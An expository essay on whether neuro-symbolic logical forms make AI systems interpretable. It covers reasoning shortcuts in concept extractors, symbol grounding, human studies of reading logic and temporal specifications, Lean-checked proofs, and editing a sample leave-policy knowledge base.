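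An example can contain the same error as the formula it is meant to test. Raza and Milic-Frayling found a case with GPT-3.5 in which the sentence was "Fiona is quiet" but both the formula and the example negated it, so the formula passed. In another case, the model merged "nice" and "kind" into one predicate, and no example described someone nice but not kind. Only five wrong answers passed verification in the GPT-3.5 experiments, and none did with GPT-4, so such failures may be rare in puzzles with short, explicit sentences. They are probably more common in contracts, where several models may make the same plausible assumption.

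Somebody has to compare the formula with the source text independently to catch a shared error. Brunello and colleagues reduced this work by having a language model flag suspicious formulas for human review. To make 90% of the FOLIO collection correct, reviewers had to check about 20% of the entries with this guidance and more than 76% without it. Most of the remaining errors are in entries that nobody reviewed because the model didn't flag them.

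## Whether a symbol means what its name suggests

To compare a formula with its source text, a reader has to know what the formula's symbols stand for. An English word like "carer" in the leave policy makes this seem obvious, but in many systems a person chose the word and a network learned when to apply it, so the network may apply it to cases the word doesn't describe. The third premise of the argument for logical forms is that the network's use of a symbol matches the meaning of its name.

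### Names that the solver ignores

Here is the leave policy again, with a code in place of every name:

- p1(c1)
- p2(c1, c2)
- p3(c1, c2)
- p2(X, Y) implies p4(X, Y)
- p3(X, Y) implies p4(X, Y)
- p1(X) and p4(X, Y) imply p5(X)

The query p5(c1) succeeds, with the same two proofs as may_take_leave(ana). Exact unification only checks whether two symbols are identical, so it makes no difference which symbols they are. (Soft unification compares embeddings, which may depend on the names.) If ρ is a renaming that never gives two symbols the same new name, then for any knowledge base K and query q,

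K proves q if and only if ρ(K) proves ρ(q).

The coded lines fit other subjects equally well. For example, c1 could be a night guard and c2 a building. If p2 means "has a key to", p3 means "knows the door code of" and p4 means "can get into", the rules describe which guards may start a shift.

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) argues against the common view that logical and probabilistic models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Its example is a small causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and whether a sprinkler is used, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the same mathematics could describe a person's sleep. The season would then affect room temperature and exercise, both of these would affect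 sleep, and sleep would affect the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, a reader could not tell which subject the diagram describes.

Wentworth grants that a causal diagram is not supposed to connect its labels to the world, but he argues that interpretability consists of making this connection. Researchers who study a neural network consider it a success to find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, because they then know what the neuron corresponds to. The equivalent task for a logical model is to work out what a predicate corresponds to while disregarding its name. Wentworth thinks people are no better at this task, and that the names, which the units of a neural network don't have, can mislead them into thinking somebody has already done it.

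Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He advised researchers to call the program's main loop G0034 instead, and then see whether they could convince anyone that it performs some part of understanding (reproduced in the post *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

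In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the underlying difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. He asked how a symbol could be linked to the things it is meant to stand for, a link called *grounding*, without a person to interpret it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) takes up his distinction between discrimination and identification. A system *discriminates* between horses and cats if it gives them different symbols. It also *identifies* them if it gives horses the symbol that means "horse" and cats the symbol that means "cat". A network that labels every horse "cat" and every cat "horse" discriminates between them perfectly without identifying either.

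### How much definitions, rules and small size help

Wentworth's argument has less force for symbols that people maintain by hand. The fact employee(ana) is in the knowledge base because a clerk found her contract. If the predicate were called p1, the clerk's manual would still state when to enter it, and anyone could repeat the check. One comment on Wentworth's post attributes the difference to learning, since a neural network designed by hand with a chosen meaning for every neuron would also be interpretable. Another commenter, who works on probabilistic programming, lists large models that people wrote and can interpret, such as the Unity game engine and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz, although no single person understands all of either.

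A written definition no longer establishes what a symbol means when a network decides which atoms are true. A manual may define "carer" as somebody who looks after a relative without pay, but if training never uses that definition, it describes only what the designers intended. To find out what the network's symbol means, we have to compare the network's outputs with real cases, as we would for a neuron.

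Rules also limit what symbols can mean. If p2 meant "is a parent of" and p4 meant "is younger than", the fourth coded line would be false, so those meanings can't both be right. But the rules may leave several meanings open. In the leave policy, exchanging "parent" and "carer" everywhere swaps F2 with F3 and R1 with R2, which leaves the same six lines. No reasoning from these lines could therefore show which predicate means "parent". In a more extreme case from Marra and colleagues, a network is given three images of digits and is required only to read them so that the first two add up to the third. It can do this by reading every image as 0.

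The size of a model also matters. A reviewer of Wentworth's post agrees with its main point but considers the title too strong. The reviewer argues that a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but that people can interpret neither if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another commenter adds that a logical or probabilistic model comes with a known method of inference. Researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known algorithm on a huge probabilistic model, and with a system built on such a model, they know this from the start.

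Both advantages matter less as the learned part grows. Knowing the inference method does not help anyone name a billion learned symbols, and there are too many to name by hand. The commenters disagree about whether future systems will need that many. Hand-written knowledge bases, such as the leave policy, have far fewer. Their weak point is the symbols that a network fills in, and a mathematical theory exists for these.

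### Pedestrians and red lights

The theory concerns reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches right answers through symbols with unintended meanings. Marconato and colleagues explain them with a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. The label of each image is whether the car may go or has to stop. A network called the *concept extractor* looks at the image and reports whether it shows a pedestrian or a red light. A fixed rule then makes the decision:

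stop if and only if (pedestrian or red light).

Training compares the decision with its label and adjusts the network when they differ. These systems usually learn without labels for the concepts themselves, here pedestrians and red lights, because such labels can be expensive to collect.

Suppose the network reports a red light whenever the image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. Its training decisions are right in all four possible situations, so training does not correct its reports. Engineers then install the network in an ambulance and add an exception that lets the vehicle proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

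| In the image | Network reports | Decision in training | Decision in an emergency | Right decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | go | stop |

In the last two rows the ambulance drives towards the pedestrian. The new rule is correct and the system applies it correctly, but the symbol "pedestrian" never becomes true.

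The fault was present before the edit. When the car stopped for a pedestrian, its trace listed a red light as the reason, so the trace misled anyone who relied on it. A formal check could also miss the fault. An engineer could prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true, because the symbol is never true.

Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts don't affect the accuracy of the answers or their agreement with the rules. A company that only needs stop-or-go decisions under the original rule could therefore ignore the shortcuts. But they harm explanations and cause problems when the network is reused, for example with an added rule or concept. If the engineers later train the network to recognize stop signs, it may merge those with red lights as well.

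### Counting the remappings

The theory describes a shortcut as a remapping of concepts. Let g be the combination of concepts actually present in an input, and let α(g) be the combination that the network reports. Let β(g) be the label that follows from g by the rules. The remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

This version covers networks that always output the same concepts for the same g. Marconato and colleagues also define shortcuts for networks that spread probability over several combinations of concepts.

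In a small task, one can count the shortcuts by hand. Suppose each image shows two bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A remapping α can send each of the four combinations to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 remappings. To keep the labels right, α must send 00 and 11 each to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to either 01 or 10. Each combination then has two options, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings fit all the labels. One is the intended reading, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

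If M combinations lead to the same label, that label contributes a factor of M^M to the number of remappings that fit. In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 remappings fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only when there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, then seven combinations lead to "stop" and 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings fit.

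These counts already assume that the training data contain every combination, so more images of the same kind would not reduce them. Marconato and colleagues review proofs that even unlimited data cannot identify the intended concepts if several combinations lead to the same label and the network is flexible enough. They also report that for many systems, including DeepProbLog, if the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts.

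A high count does not prove that training will find a shortcut, but networks do learn shortcuts in practice. Stein and colleagues studied Scallop, a system that trains a network through a program's final answers. They took the questions that Scallop answered correctly and a prompted language model answered wrongly, and checked Scallop's intermediate symbols. The symbols were right in none of these cases for CLUTRR, which uses stories about family relations, and in 14% for CLEVR, which asks about pictures of simple objects. Scallop's advantage on these questions therefore rarely came from correct symbols, though the percentages do not cover the rest of its answers.

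A third task was to identify plants from photographs of leaves, using a decision tree based on each leaf's edge, shape and texture. These symbols had no labels, so Stein and colleagues asked people to judge them. Among leaves that Scallop classified correctly and the prompted model did not, people rejected Scallop's description of the edge in 58.8% of cases and of the shape in 60.0%. They hardly agreed with one another about texture, so that symbol may have no meaning that a person could check from a photograph.

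Some of these errors arose because the program was incomplete. In one CLUTRR story, the program could not derive the answer from the true facts, and Scallop reached it by incorrectly identifying Benjamin as Timothy's son. Stein and colleagues therefore use a broader term, *symbol hallucination*, which includes cases where only wrong symbols lead to the right answer.

### Detecting shortcuts

A shortcut produces the right answers, so testing the answers can't reveal it. The most direct test is to label the concepts in some inputs and compare the labels with the concepts the network predicts. A simpler metric, concept collapse, measures how much the network merges different concepts into one. It would detect a network that merges pedestrians with red lights, but not one that swaps them.

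Without concept labels, one can train several networks on the same task and compare the concepts they predict. If the task has many shortcuts, the networks will probably learn different ones and predict different concepts. Matching predictions prove less than differing ones, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

It is also possible to examine the task before training anything. A program called countrss writes the conditions on α as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask the simpler question of whether any shortcut exists. In their smallest example, a network must assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, n₀ to n₃, using each digit once. The only rules are

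n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

One pair of images must get 0 and 3 and the other must get 1 and 2. The pairs of digits can go to the pairs of images in two ways, and each pair has two orders, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments satisfy the rules. If somebody labels n₁ as 1, n₂ must be 2 and two assignments remain (the paper gives four). A label for n₀ decides between those two.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, and it can be checked quickly. Showing that a task has none requires ruling out every alternative, and no known algorithm does this quickly in every case. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them are also hard.

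Checking only whether the rules still hold when two symbols are exchanged, as with "parent" and "carer", can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give an example in which no exchange of two symbols satisfies the rules, but moving several symbols round in a cycle does. Their program therefore searches all the assignments, and when it finds shortcuts it can add rules until only the intended assignment is left. If people label symbols instead, the number of labels needed grows in favourable cases only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments, but in the worst case they may have to label every symbol whose meaning is in doubt.

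### Removing shortcuts

The number of shortcuts a task has depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the remappings the network can learn. Each remedy changes at least one of these.

For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that a light can't be red and green at once. A network that reports a red light for every pedestrian would break this rule whenever a pedestrian appeared in front of a green light. But the rule does not exclude the opposite error, in which the network reports a pedestrian for every red light. That error would be safer in an ambulance, which would stop when it did not need to. In other tasks, such as addition, the rules are already complete, so there is no further rule to include.

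More varied training data can remove shortcuts too. Suppose a network learns to read single digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The network must read 5 correctly to get 10, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2.

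Another option is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. A network that must also predict whether the first digit is larger than the second can no longer read 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, but it could still read 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product as well as the sum. They state that this removes all shortcuts for the two original examples, but a network that swaps 4 and 5 would still get both the sum of 9 and the product of 20 right.

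Restricting the network can reduce the number of shortcuts without extra labels. In the two-bit task, a network that reads each bit separately gets every label right only if it keeps both bits or flips both, so one shortcut remains instead of 15. If the label is the sum of the bits, no shortcut remains. This method requires separate objects in known positions, which a dashcam image does not provide.

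Designers can also require the network to reconstruct the image from the reported concepts. This discourages merging, since a network that reports 4 for two different digits can't reliably draw the right one. It does not prevent exchanges, because a network that always reports 6 for a 5 can still draw a 5 from the symbol 6.

The most direct remedy is to label concepts in the training data. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that learns the shape, colour and size of objects with as little as 1% of the concept labels. But in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misclassify the others.

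Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get more from each label by using *prototypes*. The network turns each input into an embedding z. The prototype m(c) of a concept c is the average embedding of its labelled examples, or simply the embedding of the example if there is only one. The network then assigns probabilities by distance:

p(c) = exp(−‖z − m(c)‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m(c′)‖²),

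where the sum covers all the concepts c′ that exclude one another. If an input has a squared distance of 1 from one prototype and 3 from the only other one, the nearer concept gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. In an ordinary network, the unlabelled inputs affect training only through the rules, which may favour no reading over another. With prototypes, an input's similarity to the labelled examples also counts.

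With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd, a task about adding handwritten digits, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of shapes. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that inputs with the same concept cluster around one prototype. Clean images of digits probably fit this assumption better than street scenes like those in BDD-OIA. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report improvements on BDD-OIA too, but Marconato and colleagues list both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as failing to remove all shortcuts there.

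When shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains an ensemble of usually five to ten networks and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. In the driving task, one network might classify pedestrians and red lights all as red lights, and another might classify them all as pedestrians, while both networks recognise green lights. Their averaged predictions are then uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. People can use this to decide which symbols to distrust and which inputs to label next.

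A single network often can't represent this uncertainty, because many systems treat concepts as independent. For an image of the bits 1 and 0, a network that accounts for the shortcut should give 10 and 01 a probability of 0.5 each. If it treats the bits as independent, each is 1 with probability 0.5, so 11 gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though it leads to the wrong label.

Renaming the symbols after training fixes only some errors. If a network always reports 8 for the digit 4 and 4 for the digit 8, swapping the two names corrects the symbols. If a network reports "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, renaming the symbol "red light or pedestrian" would make the trace accurate, but the ambulance rule would still have no symbol for pedestrians alone.

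### Concept bottlenecks

One part of a *concept bottleneck model* predicts concepts that people have defined, and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. People can inspect the concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes. Marra and colleagues note that this depends on choosing a suitable vocabulary and usually on labels for every concept. Needing those labels removes an advertised benefit of many neuro-symbolic systems, their ability to learn from final answers.

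In most of these models the second part is also learned, often as a simple weighted sum, which adds another possible source of error. Marconato and colleagues describe *joint reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model gets right answers from wrong concepts, wrong rules or both. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could code even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and learn to subtract the second code from the first. It would be right on all the training pairs but would give −1 for the missing kind. Labelling the concepts would not solve this problem, because they are already correct and the error is in the rule.

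Some newer versions avoid manual labelling by having a pretrained language or vision model supply the concepts. Marra and colleagues warn that these systems may inherit the model's mistakes about what the concepts mean.

### Language models as concept extractors

A prompted language model has learned how people use words such as "pedestrian" from its training text, not from the final answers of the program it feeds, so an ambiguous rule can't teach it the wrong meanings. This reliance on word meanings also limits Wentworth's argument. The solver treats carer and p3 alike, but a language model that translates sentences into atoms needs either the word or a definition to use the symbol correctly.

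Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to have some of the same effects as concept labels and training on several tasks. For example, a model has to distinguish colours from shapes to match huge numbers of images with their captions. But they also cite research from 2025 in which pretrained models of this kind failed to identify some basic visual concepts. It is still unknown whether these models learn reasoning shortcuts of their own, and they expect that answering this question will require extending the current theory.

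Stein and colleagues compared networks trained on final answers with prompted models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The best prompted model was more accurate than the trained networks by 39 percentage points on the family stories and 15 points on CLEVR, but less accurate by 11 points on sums of five digits, 25 points on handwritten arithmetic and 31 points on leaves. The gap generally narrowed as the prompted models got larger. Adding slight noise to the images reduced the trained networks' accuracy more than the prompted models', which suggests that the trained networks had adapted to peculiarities of the datasets.

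People often rejected Scallop's symbols, so the prompted model's lower scores on leaves do not show that its symbols were worse. A designer who picks the system with the most right answers may therefore pick the one whose trace is less trustworthy. But the comparison covered five benchmarks and checked symbols mainly where the two systems disagreed, so it does not establish how often a prompted model's symbols are right.

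A language model's concepts can also differ from the intended ones when a company gives a word its own meaning. In ordinary English, a carer may be paid. If the company means only unpaid carers and the prompt gives only the predicate's name, the model will probably write carer(ana, leo) for a paid carer too. Including the company's definition in the prompt should help, but checking whether the model follows it requires comparing its output with labelled cases.

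## Whether people can read formulas and proofs

The fourth premise of the argument for logical forms is that people can follow the formulas and proofs. This matters even if every formula matches its source and every predicate means what its name suggests, but researchers seldom test it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications written in temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, and also found few experiments with people.

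Reading can mean several things. To read R2, a person only has to know what "implies", "carer" and "guardian" mean. To follow Ana's proof, they have to check a few steps about two named people. Foreseeing what the whole policy implies is much harder, because they have to work out who gets leave under any set of facts, including cases nobody has thought of yet.

### Reading rules and working out single cases

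Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested how well people can apply small logic programs. In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students, all with some training in Prolog, saw a family tree and the rules for a predicate called p. One such rule was

p(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), mother(Z, Y).

The four definitions were of grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. For each one, the students answered seven questions, such as whether p(john, sam) is true.

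Some students saw the predicates "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2". Average scores were higher with the familiar names for all four definitions, though the difference was clearly significant only for grandfather. Students who recognised what p meant also answered more questions correctly. People seem to use names as a shortcut, whereas a solver ignores them, so a misleading name is more dangerous for a human reader.

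The length of a definition mattered less than its structure. Great-grandparent takes eight rules without a helper predicate or three with one, and students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on it. Ancestor takes only four rules, but students averaged about 4.2. Ancestor is defined in terms of itself, as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so the reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly to its own results. Students also did ancestor last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

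In the second experiment, 43 students read about an invented chemistry whose rules had the same structure as those for grandparent. Twenty-two of them first tried to work out the rules from examples. Only one succeeded, and the rest averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. After these 21 students saw the four rules, which a learning program had produced, their average rose to 5.24. The students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33. Explicit rules helped, but even students with a background in logic got between a quarter and two fifths of the answers wrong.

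Rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources. A program learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into explanations using text and pictures. They compared 29 people who saw the explanations during training with 29 who saw only the right moves.

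For positions winnable in two moves, the rule was to make a move that creates two open pairs and leaves the opponent none. People who saw this explanation chose better moves than those who did not. For positions that took three moves to win, people performed worse after seeing the explanation. The rule for these positions has seven clauses, while people's descriptions of their own strategies suggested that they could manage only two, or four in a group of students. The researchers propose a *cognitive window*: an explanation harms performance if it is too complex to learn, and does not help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem without it.

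The exact limits are uncertain because the groups were small. The players also had to remember the rules, whereas an auditor can look them up. But an auditor working through a long chain of rules still has to keep track of the intermediate conclusions.

### Foreseeing what the rules allow

Siu and colleagues tested people on a harder task, judging everything that a specification allows. Their specifications used *signal temporal logic*, which puts conditions on values over time, for example that a robot must reach a place within a certain period and always stay away from another robot. A blue team of robots played capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win the game for blue, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification.

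The 62 participants, 13 of whom knew formal methods well, each judged 30 specifications and averaged 45% correct. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which are the ones an auditor most needs to catch. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

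Unfamiliar symbols do not explain these results. Some questions presented the specification in English, with each condition on its own line. Participants preferred this format, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan, without considering all the other plans the specification allowed.

In an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better, as one would expect if single cases are easier, but they had all studied the logic and chose between two answers instead of three. Training may not be enough for the harder task. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance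 with active learning, a standard teaching method.

### How clear rules combine

Foreseeing consequences is hard partly because rules interact. Suppose the company offers a first-aid course to carers and wants its mentors to attend. The training department adds a rule:

mentor(X, Y) implies carer(X, Y).

Anyone can read this rule, and it does what the department wanted. But R2 makes every carer a guardian, and R3 gives leave to employees who are guardians, so every employee who mentors a trainee can now take leave. None of the three rules mentions both mentors and leave, so someone who reads them one at a time can easily miss the connection.

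The number of possible combinations of rules grows much faster than the number of rules. A knowledge base with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules and about 166 million groups of three. Most groups do not interact, and a program can discard rules that share no predicates, but the remaining rules can still combine in many ways. If a conclusion depends on a chain of ten predicates and each predicate has two rules, those 20 rules give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to reach the conclusion.

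Cyc is the best-known very large knowledge base written largely by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to express common sense in logic. Published counts are inconsistent about whether they include simple facts as well as general rules, but recent ones exceed 20 million entries. At ten seconds per entry, reading 20 million entries once would take about 28 years of full-time work, not counting time to consider how they interact.

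Someone inspecting a single conclusion needs to read only its proof, which may contain a handful of entries even if the knowledge base has millions, but someone auditing the whole system can't limit their reading this way. Proofs can also get longer as the number of rules grows. In *AI That Is Simultaneously Logical and Intuitive*, Aaron Bembenek, who is developing tools for automated reasoning, proves that Socrates is mortal from twelve rules and facts. He expects such reasoning to become hard to follow and hard to relate to the real world in systems with thousands of rules.

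### Checking a proof without understanding it

A computer can check a proof that no person could read. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and about 45% of them came with code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, explains that Lean can check the steps of a proof, but a person has to read the theorem's statement and definitions to find out what the proof establishes.

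Even a short formal statement can be hard to read correctly. The post gives a two-line attempt in Lean to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the code states something false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

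Definitions can be far longer. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Lean accepted a proof of it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem unprovable.

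A correct proof may also prove something other than what a reader expects. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

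A computer check gives people a reason to believe a theorem without showing them why it is true. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores. People can trust the result without reading those lines, but they need a different account of the proof to understand it.

The leave policy differs from mathematics in one important way. Mathematicians largely agree on their axioms, while the policy's own rules and facts act as its axioms, and these are what an auditor may doubt. A company can still use the same division of labour by writing a short requirement and having a program check the rules against it, for example that only employees get leave:

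may_take_leave(X) implies employee(X).

The original policy meets this requirement whatever facts about employees, parents and carers a clerk enters, because R3 is the only rule that grants leave and it requires employment. A program could run the same check on thousands of rules, and the auditor would have to read only one line. But the check finds only the problems that somebody thought to rule out. The policy still meets this requirement after the training department adds its rule about mentors, so the check would miss the problem that rule causes.

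### Paraphrases and questions

Defenders of logical forms can reply that users don't have to read formulas, because the system can describe a rule in ordinary language, summarise a proof or answer questions. Ye and Yin (2026) tested this approach with requirements for machines in *Feedback Makes Perfect*. A language model translates a requirement into signal temporal logic, and the system translates the formula back into English. The user either accepts the result or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the model tries again.

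One requirement was that a projector blind must stay closed for the next five minutes, but the first formula only required it to be closed at some moment during that time. The error was obvious from the English version of the formula, and after the user objected, the model replaced "at some time" with "at all times". On 500 requirements written by experts, this process raised the accuracy of strong models from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the specific feedback with a plain instruction to try again. They also ran 280 sessions with users and report that the results supported the method's reliability.

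These results do not conflict with the 45% accuracy in the capture-the-flag experiment, because the tasks differed. Ye and Yin's users had to compare one formula's meaning with what they wanted, not work out every way a machine could satisfy it. A faithful paraphrase of the rule about mentors would read "anyone who mentors a person counts as that person's carer", and the training department would accept it.

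A paraphrase is also another translation that somebody has to trust, especially if a language model writes it. Suppose the formula for the blind is wrong, but the model's paraphrase describes the user's likely intent, that the blind stays closed throughout, instead of the formula. The user would accept the wrong formula. Ye and Yin acknowledge that a user's acceptance is only as reliable as the translation back into English and does not prove the formula right. In their experiments, these translations agreed with expert judgments in 99.5% of cases. But PolicyGuard has 95 rules, and if each judgment had an independent 99.5% chance of being correct, the chance that all 95 were correct would be about 62%.

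People's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that they would notice an error. *SpecSyn* (2026) asked 17 graduate students to rate 70 pairs of program code and formal specifications, most of them from automatic tools. The students gave SpecSyn's specifications good ratings for clarity and for capturing what the code was meant to do. But they did not have to identify wrong specifications, and participants in the capture-the-flag experiment readily accepted wrong ones.

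Language models' ratings are no better a guide. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), language models explained logic programs for finding faults in electrical circuits. Three models, two of which had helped write the explanations, then rated them. For two tasks from earlier studies, a game and a sorting method, the three models gave explanations produced in the same way higher ratings than experts' templates. Some highly rated explanations of the circuit programs contained a critical error, so the researchers chose correct ones by hand for a trial with people. Among the 144 participants analysed, those who read the models' explanations did no better than those who learned from feedback alone. In an exploratory analysis, short explanations by experts did help participants who had started well. These explanations covered only the main decision rule, while the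 models' were longer and more detailed.

A conventional program can write the paraphrases instead, as with controlled English, so that the same formula always produces the same sentence. Pictures may also help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines, so that people without training in logic can see when each condition has to hold. Both methods avoid a second language model, but they describe one formula at a time, so the reader still has to work out how the formulas combine.

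People can check how rules combine by asking the system questions. A personnel officer could ask whether an employee who is only a mentor may take leave. The solver would apply all the rules and return a proof for that one case, which the officer could check. Declarative debugging similarly makes reading easier by asking a person about one conclusion at a time. If the officer asks in English, a translator has to turn the question into a query, which the officer should also check. The officer also has to think of asking about mentors, though a program could suggest cases by listing every kind of fact that can lead to leave.

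## Editing rules and facts, and predicting the effect

The training department's rule about mentors added only one line to the policy but gave leave to people the line did not mention. An edit can also do less than its author wants. The fifth premise of the argument for logical forms is that edits have the effects their editors expect. To test it, we must distinguish a small change in the text of a knowledge base from a small change in what the text implies.

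### Changes to the text and changes to the conclusions

Let C(K) be the set of facts that a solver can derive from a knowledge base K. For the original six lines of the leave policy, C(K) contains the three stored facts plus guardian(ana, leo) and may_take_leave(ana). If a clerk deletes R1, C(K) stays the same, because F3 and R2 still imply that Ana is a guardian. If the clerk instead deletes F1, which is also one line, C(K) loses both F1 and may_take_leave(ana).

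Deleting R1 can still matter later. If Ana stops caring for Leo and the clerk removes F3, she loses her leave even though she is still his parent. She would have kept it if R1 had still been there, although the removal of F3 looks like the cause.

An editor can predict some effects without running the solver. Rules like R1 to R3 are *monotonic*, meaning that adding a line never removes a conclusion and deleting a line never adds one. The predicates also limit which conclusions an edit can change. R2 leads from carer to guardian, and R3 leads from guardian to may_take_leave, so deleting R2 can change who counts as a guardian and who gets leave, but not who counts as an employee. A program can follow these links through thousands of rules and list every predicate that an edit might affect. The list is reliable only if the prover requires symbols to match exactly, since a prover that accepts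 similar symbols may use another rule in place of the deleted one.

A program can find the actual effect of an edit by deriving all the conclusions before and after it and displaying the difference. For the rule about mentors, it would list every employee who gains leave, provided that the records already contain some mentors. A stronger check is to determine whether two versions of the rules produce the same conclusions from every possible set of facts. An algorithm can always determine this for rules like those in the leave policy, but none can do so for every rule set in which predicates depend on themselves, as "ancestor" does.

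### Six ways to end Ana's leave

Suppose a manager decides that Ana should not get leave and asks the clerk to change the knowledge base accordingly. The clerk has to break both proofs, which use these lines:

- {R3, F1, R1, F2}
- {R3, F1, R2, F3}

Removing F1 or R3 breaks both proofs. Otherwise, the clerk must remove R1 or F2 to break the first and R2 or F3 to break the second, which gives four more options. All six are *minimal repairs*, meaning that putting back any removed line would restore Ana's leave.

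| Lines removed | Is Ana still Leo's guardian? | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Yes | None |
| R3 | Yes | Nobody gets leave |
| F2 and F3 | No | None |
| F2 and R2 | No | People recorded only as carers no longer count as guardians |
| R1 and F3 | No | People recorded only as parents no longer count as guardians |
| R1 and R2 | No | Nobody counts as a guardian, so nobody gets leave |

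Logic gives this list of repairs, but the right one depends on why Ana should not get leave. The clerk should remove F1 if Ana has left the company, R3 if the company has ended the scheme, and F2 and F3 if somebody entered both of her family records by mistake. Choosing the repair that removes the fewest lines would not help, because deleting one person's employment record and abolishing leave for everyone each remove one line.

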